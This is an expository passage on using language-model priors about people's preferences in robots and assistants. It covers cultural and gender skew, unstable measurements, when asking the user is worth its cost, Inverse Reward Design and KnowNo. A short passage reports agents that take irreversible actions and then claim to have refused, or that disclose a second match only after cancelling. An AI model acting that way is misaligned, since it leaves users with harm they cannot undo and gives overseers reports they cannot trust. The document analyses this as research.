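In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on different personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large American election survey, but the individual answers varied too little to stand in for real respondents. A prior based on such answers could therefore get the average right but badly underestimate how much people differ.

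When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among real respondents, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's log-loss would be about 3.6 for Russians and 1.8 for Americans, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, even though most Americans agreed with the model. Too little variation in the model's answers therefore harms its predictions even for the population it resembles most.

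For a weight θ and a person's known characteristics z, such as their country, the total variation has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid z)\big]$$

Preferences vary between groups and between people in the same group. The ChatGPT personas and the Russian example show too little variation within groups, while other studies find too little between groups. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with survey data from 90 societies on 150 everyday scenarios. The models understated the differences between societies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt wording.

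A designer can fix the first problem without knowing anything about the users, by widening the prior as Arcanjo and colleagues did. The second problem is harder, because widening the prior doesn't show in which direction a Jordanian's preferences differ from an American's, though it does at least let the agent learn this.

Studies that compare averages can't detect a loss of variation within groups. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) objects that most research on cultural values compares averages. In such a study, a model could score very well for Japan by giving every Japanese user the same typical Japanese answer.

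### Are the measurements stable?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the results of much of this research depend more on the questionnaire's format than on the model. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the presentation, for example by listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of the full answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

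They also tested whether models can imitate people from a given country. With a simple prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from those of real populations as the populations' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9. By this measure, an average Nigerian's answers are closer to an average German's than the answers of a model imitating a German are. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing country-level summaries with single answers. If half of a country strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, its average is in the middle, and a model that imitates any one citizen perfectly will still be far from it.

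Their best-known example concerns an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. This is a strong reason not to read the ranking as a deep conviction. But agents sometimes have to choose, for example when two callers need the only ambulance, and the four-point scale may be the better guide to what an agent would do then.

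Later work confirms the instability but also finds that the general lean survives it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on a map of national values using ten survey questions. For each model and question they computed

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio divides noise, which is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between prompt wordings, by signal, which is the variation between models. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases, and changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the half of the map where countries emphasise self-expression, as Western countries tend to. These included all four Chinese models (three versions of Qwen2.5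 and one of Yi), so a model from a Chinese developer does not necessarily express a Chinese outlook.

The two findings are compatible because the ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from each other, not how much they differ from countries. If every model leans a similar way, the denominator is small and the ratio is high. It is then hard to tell which model is more Western, but quite easy to tell that the group as a whole leans Western. The everyday-norms study supports this reading, since its result held for every wording of the prompt. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt had a moderate effect on how models described their own values but hardly any effect on their decisions in scenarios.

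Another reply is that inconsistent answers contain information. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models make every pairwise choice among 50 items, with several wordings and both orders. In a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking can produce that circle, and random noise around one ranking could not account for how often such circles appeared. A mixture of rankings can:

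$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Ranking k applies with probability π_k and gives item i the score θ_ik, and α_k is the chance of a random pick. If the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

This looks like a prior over reward hypotheses, with π_k as the weights. If the rankings correspond to different groups of people, averaging the model's answers would discard the variation that a prior should capture. However, the same method found almost five rankings in OLMo 3 7B's judgments of which American city has more people. Each city has only one population, so several rankings can also come from incomplete knowledge or competing rules of thumb. Chawla and colleagues did not test whether the weights match the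 shares of real people who hold each view.

### Gender and occupation

Gender, like country, can shape a prior. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman who work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Both models assigned a higher probability than human participants did to the man being the pilot. They did not do so in a similar puzzle about a doctor and a nurse, where GPT-4o's probabilities were close to people's and Claude's were slightly closer to 50–50 (medians of 0.73 and 0.67).

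Vitali and Banaji describe the models' priors about pilots as inflated, but the comparison is with what people answered, not with actual employment. If 95% of pilots are men and 80% of flight attendants are women, which is roughly right for the United States, the probability that the man is the pilot is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20} = 0.99$$

So the models may have been better calibrated than the people. But a high prior that is accurate about a group can still give one of its members a bad first experience, for example if an airline's assistant offers a woman pilot the cabin crew's schedule.

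The likelihoods were more clearly wrong. After giving the prior, each model was told that one of the two people had talked to air traffic control or, in the hospital version, had performed surgery. In almost every trial, the models put the chance that a flight attendant or a nurse would do this at exactly zero. A single such observation then makes the posterior 100% whatever the prior was, which removes any gender skew. But a zero likelihood, like a zero prior, rules out a possibility permanently, so if the system misidentified who was on the radio, no later evidence could correct the mistake.

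### From answers to actions

A skew in the language model's answer doesn't always change what a robot does. Suppose 45% of owners want old tickets thrown away, and wrongly binning a ticket is as bad as wrongly keeping one. With a calibrated prior, the robot's first action is to leave every ticket alone. If its prior comes from a language model that estimates the share at 55%, it bins them all instead. If the true share is 20% and the model estimates 30%, the skew is also ten percentage points, but the robot still leaves every ticket alone.

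Even the calibrated robot is wrong about 45% of its owners, all in the same direction. It chooses the most likely option each time, so every owner gets what a modest majority prefers, and people with minority tastes are worse off.

In the car survey, the effect depends on how the agent uses the prior. For Chinese buyers, a shopping assistant that only displays the top-ranked car would be correct 43.6% of the time with the language model's prior and 36.3% without it. An agent that uses the probabilities to judge its own certainty would do slightly worse on average with the prior than without it.

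The opinion polls measured only answers, so it is an inference that a robot or assistant would act on the liberal or Western lean in those answers. Research on stated and enacted values suggests that this inference is unreliable. According to the summary in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that three common methods extract from a model and the model's behaviour in scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a separate comparison of stated and revealed preferences that also found large differences.

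Khan and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer to testing behaviour. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and five models rated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term thinking. Asking the model to act as a career coach or an applicant instead of a hiring manager also changed preferences on three. Preferences about hierarchy changed very little. A company using such a system could therefore favour different kinds of applicant depending on a line in the prompt. The ratings are hard to attribute to cultural preference, though, because a rewrite in one tone may also be a better letter.

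In another experiment, Vitali and Banaji tested whether a model's judgment of a person affects how it treats them. Claude and GPT-4o read about someone who had said that a man who performs surgery is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who does. Both models rated this person harshly. When they could share a small sum of imaginary money, Claude gave this person nothing but gave 15 cents to someone who considered the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents respectively. Because the two models had expressed similar opinions, a survey of those opinions would not have predicted the difference in their payments.

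The best evidence from a working system is the Naver Webtoon test, where one of GPT-4.1's priors raised clicks mainly among men and boys and the other lowered them among younger women. The language model's guesses affected the recommender's behaviour, but the test does not show why the results differed by gender and age. GPT-4.1 may have misjudged what women like, or the comments it scored highly may have differed in some other way.

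Bayley and colleagues found signs of a systematic error in simulated Americans' views on which immigrants to admit, but their agent only predicted survey answers and made no admission decisions.

### Fitting the prior to the user

Giving the language model a profile of each car buyer did not improve its accuracy in either country. Accuracy fell by 4 points in the United States and by 1 in China, although neither change was statistically significant. As with the credit cards, the profiles contained little that helps predict a choice, since even the population prior gained essentially nothing from them.

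Demographic labels seem to be a poor basis for prediction in politics too. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American survey of policy opinions. The models were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak at predicting the opinions of subgroups, a task that advocates of simulated respondents often consider a strength. In the everyday-norms study, most of the real respondents were students. When this fact was added to the prompt, GPT-5's new estimates had a correlation of only 0.73 with its old ones across societies for the average scenario. A designer whose users are Kenyan students may therefore get a noticeably different prior by writing "a person from Kenya" instead of "a student from Kenya".

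Other methods change the model's internal state. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three open models towards four target cultures this way. They measured values with everyday dilemmas because survey questions often get neutral answers. Some models shifted much more readily than others, and steering a model along one dimension of values also shifted it along another. These two dimensions are also correlated among people, so the side effect may be right for a typical member of the culture, but it would be wrong for, say, a religious user whose other views are unconventional.

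Local behaviour is a more dependable source. A population prior built from only about 90 choices by six Chinese car buyers matched the language model's log-loss. The user's own choices also help. After 12 of them, the language model's prior was right 54.2% of the time in China, only a percentage point behind the population prior, though its log-loss was still worse (1.006 against 0.923).

A designer with even less data could keep the language model's ratios between weights and fit a single multiplier λ to local choices, making the prior's centre λμ. Arcanjo and colleagues did not try this, but it suits their findings in China, where the language model's ranking of cars was useful but its probabilities were not. In the example of the two cars, a multiplier of 0.24 turns the 70% prediction into 55%, which brings the log-loss for Chinese buyers just below that of a coin toss. American buyers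 would have a separate multiplier, slightly above one.

Local data also leaves people out. The Chinese half of the survey covered new-car buyers in three cities, so a prior fitted to it describes urban people who can afford a new car. The language model's prior might be no worse for a farmer looking for a second-hand van.

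## Irreversible first actions and when to ask

A shopping assistant that shows the wrong car first can show another, but a robot that throws out a box of old letters can learn from the owner's reaction only after the letters are gone.

### What average regret leaves out

Most of the tests so far scored an agent by its average accuracy, log-loss or regret over many decisions. Suppose one robot tidies slightly badly and loses 0.02 on each of 1,000 decisions. Another makes 999 perfect decisions and one that destroys a keepsake worth 20. Both have an average regret of 0.02. Feedback can reduce the first robot's losses, but a better posterior won't recover any of the second robot's loss. The recommenders' regret formula also assumes that every visitor arrives with a fresh set of options, so a misaligned prior does harm only until enough feedback has come in.

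Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and that the algorithms essentially work by trying everything. They instead treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding it in every round. A robot that scores 0.99 every day for 100 days has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, while one that scores 1 on 99 days and 0 on the other has the same average score but no chance of avoiding it.

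An earlier proof shows that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable in the usual sense, the rate of questions can fall towards zero without making catastrophe nearly certain. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Its agent has to transfer knowledge between similar situations. This could go wrong in a living room, where the agent might treat a shoebox of letters like a similar-looking shoebox of receipts.

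### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the tidying robot finds a closed box. Discarding it is worth 1 if the owner wants clear space, −20 if the owner wants keepsakes kept, and −2 if the owner wants nothing disturbed. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The robot can also ask a question that settles which of the three is true, at a cost of 0.1 for the bother. (These numbers are invented too.)

With prior weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, discarding the box immediately is worth

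$$0.97 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 20 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.55$$

If the robot asks first, it discards the box only if the owner wants clear space, so asking is worth 0.97 − 0.1, or 0.87. The robot should therefore ask. Suppose instead that the language model is overconfident and gives weights of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. Discarding then appears to be worth 0.976 and asking 0.898, so the robot discards the box without asking.

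If the first set of weights matches the true shares of owners, both priors predict "clear space" and are right 97% of the time. Their log-losses differ only modestly, at 0.15 and 0.21. But over 1,000 owners, the overconfident robot ends up 320 worse off than the one that asks, and it destroys the keepsakes of about 20 people. A test could easily miss the problem, because a random sample of 100 owners, the size of the test groups for Agentic-Priors, has a 13% chance of including nobody who wants keepsakes kept. Overconfidence is also the error to expect, since language models often state ranges that are too narrow.

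In general, let U(a, R) be the worth of action a if R is the person's reward function, and let c be the cost of a question that reveals R. The robot should ask when

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_a U(a,R)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_R\big[U(a,R)\big] > c$$

The first term is what the robot can expect if it learns R before acting, and the second is the best it can expect if it acts now. When the best immediate action is to discard the box, the difference is the expected loss that asking avoids. That loss is 0.02 × 20 + 0.01 × 2, or 0.42, under the first prior and 0.022 under the second. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

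The possible loss is so large that a weight of just 0.5% on "keep keepsakes" is enough to justify asking the owner. The prior therefore has to be right about a preference that one owner in 200 holds. If the hypothesis is missing from the list, it adds nothing to the expected loss, and even a robot that asks may leave the right answer out of the choices it offers.

The rule also gives no value to a question whose answer wouldn't change what the robot does. OPEN's measure, expected information gain, doesn't take this into account. Finding out which of the three hypotheses is true yields 0.22 bits under the first prior, while finding out whether the owner sorts books by author or by colour could yield a full bit but matters much less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise information gain for this reason. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a program computes the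 regret that could result from leaving each hidden fact unknown. The benchmark also includes, as a control, facts that don't affect the best plan.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires of the user. Across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Its advantage was as large as 1.36 utility points when questions demanded a lot of effort.

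### Corrections and fixed rules

Asking is often unnecessary if the owner can undo the action. Suppose the robot puts the box in the hall for a week, and an owner who objects loses only 0.5 by having to fetch it back. Acting immediately is then worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.955, which is more than the 0.87 from asking. This assumes the owner looks in the hall before the week is over.

REVOIR, the system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes this comparison explicitly. The value it assigns to acting includes what it could learn and gain from the user's correction. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often estimated that a question would add nothing. On the household tasks, it satisfied more preferences than the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6%. Ordinary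 reasoning models without this calculation asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. But REVOIR's estimates depend on the weights that a language model gives to possible intentions, so overconfident weights would make it ask fewer questions too.

A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user must approve every "always" action, and a language model decides which "maybe" actions need approval. Whether an action needs approval doesn't depend on how sure the agent is about the user's wishes.

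For the tidying robot, such a rule would mean asking before every discard. Asking loses 0.078 per box if the 0.998 prior is correct and gains 0.32 if the true shares are 97%, 2% and 1%. The rule is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-five chance that the prior is overconfident in this way. But owners who get the same question about every box may stop reading it.

Either method helps only if the agent asks before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studied cancellations where more than one item matched the request. In one version of the test, when Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned the other match 63% of the time, too late for the user to prevent the cancellation.

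### Inverse Reward Design

The overconfident robot could be more cautious if it took its reward function less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that the designer chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. The written reward therefore gives little evidence about the true reward in situations the designer never considered.

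Let θ̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and θ the true weights. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that θ̃ produces in the training environment. The model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta)$$

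Z(θ) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. In the paper's example, a designer trains a robot to cross dirt and grass, and forgets about lava. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight then has no effect on the likelihood, so the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before seeing the reward.

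Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the average weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and score each step of a route by the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, \theta_i \cdot \phi(s)$$

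Here ξ is a route and s a position on it. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because a single sampled θ would then have to be pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once. The method also needs a reference point, because the worst case depends on what counts as zero reward. Assigning zero reward to the average features from training worked best, and this makes the robot prefer familiar terrain.

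Inverse Reward Design tested its method on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards, and counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava that the designer had never needed. In a second version, two sensors agreed during training, but afterwards one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both versions, fewer runs touched lava with this method than with a robot that followed the written reward literally.

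The two harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The Inverse Reward Design robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a direct function of those measurements. Both it and the literal robot did worse when the reward came from a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The Inverse Reward Design robot had to fit a linear reward to routes planned on the classified terrain, but the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the raw measurements. No person took part in any version, and the designer's mistakes followed the paper's own simple assumptions.

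The same idea applies to rewards that language models write. If Eureka selects a reward program in a simulated flat with no keepsakes, the lack of any mention of keepsakes in the program is no evidence that the owner doesn't care about them.

Worst-case planning has two problems when the uncertainty is about a person's wishes. First, it ignores probabilities. If "keep keepsakes" is among the sampled rewards, the robot leaves every box alone, whether that hypothesis has a weight of 20% or 0.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Second, its caution still depends on the prior. A sample of 50 rewards has a 64% chance of including a hypothesis with a weight of 2%, but only a 5% chance if an overconfident model gives that hypothesis a weight of 0.1%.

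Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the system ask the designer to compare reward functions, and the system did substantially better than the original method in new environments.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Inverse Reward Design reacts to new situations but cannot check whether its probabilities are right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) builds its method, KnowNo, around that check. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

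1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the user's instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave", and writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks an option by its letter, and the probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. Beforehand, people have labelled the right option in N calibration scenarios. The system finds a threshold that the right option's score reached in a little over the target share of them.
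4. In a new scene, every option at or above the threshold stays. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks the user to choose.

With 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st highest score the model gave to a right option. Suppose this is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both score above the threshold, so both remain options and the robot asks.

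The reason this works is simple. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 341 is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In symbols, if C(x) is the set of remaining options for scene x, y is the right one and ε is the permitted error rate,

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

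This guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are badly calibrated, though the sets then get larger and the robot asks more often. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score a correct option receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

Turning coverage into a success rate also requires assuming that the user answers truthfully, that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. New scenes have to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes.

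In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were in the prompt. In another, a mobile robot fetched and put away things in an office kitchen. "Simple Set" in the table is an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of score until their probabilities reach a given total. The researchers tuned that total so that Simple Set produced as many correct plans as KnowNo.

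| | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Food sorting, no questions | | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no questions | | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo hit its targets for correct plans with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of sorting trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan. In a version without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 also reached the 85% target despite a bias towards certain letters, but it needed help in 86% of cases to do so.

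### Coverage and stakes

Unlike the value-of-information rule, KnowNo can correct an overconfident prior. Suppose the language model gives three reward hypotheses the weights 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 for every owner, when the true shares of owners are 97%, 2% and 1%. About 3% of calibration owners then have a reward weighted at only 0.001, more than the 2% that a 98% target allows. The threshold therefore falls to 0.001, all three hypotheses stay, and the robot asks about the box.

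With a target of 85%, the method keeps only "clear space", so the robot discards the box without asking. The guarantee still holds, because 97% is more than 85%. KnowNo counts a lost keepsake as one error, the same as a block on the wrong side of a bowl, so the designer has to account for the stakes when setting the target. Here a wrong discard has an average penalty of 14 and a question has a penalty of 0.1, so asking is better once the chance of error exceeds 0.7%. That means a target of about 99.3%, which requires at least about 140 labelled examples, because with fewer the method has to keep every option. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity.

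### Later versions

*LBAP* (2024), an early follow-up, combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of what the robot can physically do. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to produce smaller sets and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a language model choose among descriptions of the outcomes, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several options remain, the robot asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical demonstration.

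The system also contains a language-model prior. The model lists possible intentions behind the instruction and gives each a probability, then judges the outcomes under each intention:

$$P(y \mid \text{instruction}) = \sum_{R} P(y \mid R)\,P(R \mid \text{instruction})$$

Suppose the user says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that answers directly picks the right-hand hole with high confidence. Listing intentions first raises the possibility that the user is left-handed, which moves some probability to "none of the above".

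On one simulated task and two real ones, combining this prior with conformal prediction met the 85% target with fewer questions than direct scoring or step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes led the robot to ask almost every time. When instructions for placing a cup were ambiguous, an uncalibrated system raised the basic robot's success rate by 15 percentage points, and calibrated questions added another 15. Each test had only 40 scenarios, drawn from the same distribution as the 80 used for calibration.

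### People unlike the calibration sample

The guarantee applies to average coverage over everyone in the calibration distribution, so it can hold overall and still fail for a minority. If 10% of owners treasure their keepsakes, coverage could be 13% for them and 93% for everyone else and still average 85%.

It can also fail outright when the robot moves to a different population. Suppose the designer calibrates for a 95% target on owners whose wishes split 97%, 2% and 1%, then sells the robot to older people whose wishes split 60%, 35% and 5%. Only "clear space" passes the threshold, so coverage falls to 60%, and the robot throws out boxes that 40% of owners wanted left alone. It doesn't ask them first, because it doesn't ask when only one option passes.

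*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage falls by at most ρ, the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. Here ρ is 0.37, so the theorem guarantees only 58% coverage. The guarantee is weakest for unusual users, and the language model's prior is also likely to be wrong about them.

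The calibrated population can be very narrow. In the sorting experiment, all scenarios used the tastes of one simulated person, who likes eggs and most fruit and dislikes doughnuts and sweets. The 75% success target therefore does not apply to someone who loves doughnuts.

If the designer knows how the new users differ, reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities this requires are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly for complex data. A robot can also watch for a change by comparing each new example with the old ones, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests. This takes several examples, so if the robot gets them by discarding boxes, some owners will lose their letters before it detects the change.

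Ren and colleagues envisage collecting the calibration data in the user's own home, which would remove the difference between populations. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half. At 0.1 per question, the owner would lose 40, twice the value of the box of keepsakes, so the labelling makes sense only if the robot will make many such decisions in the same home.
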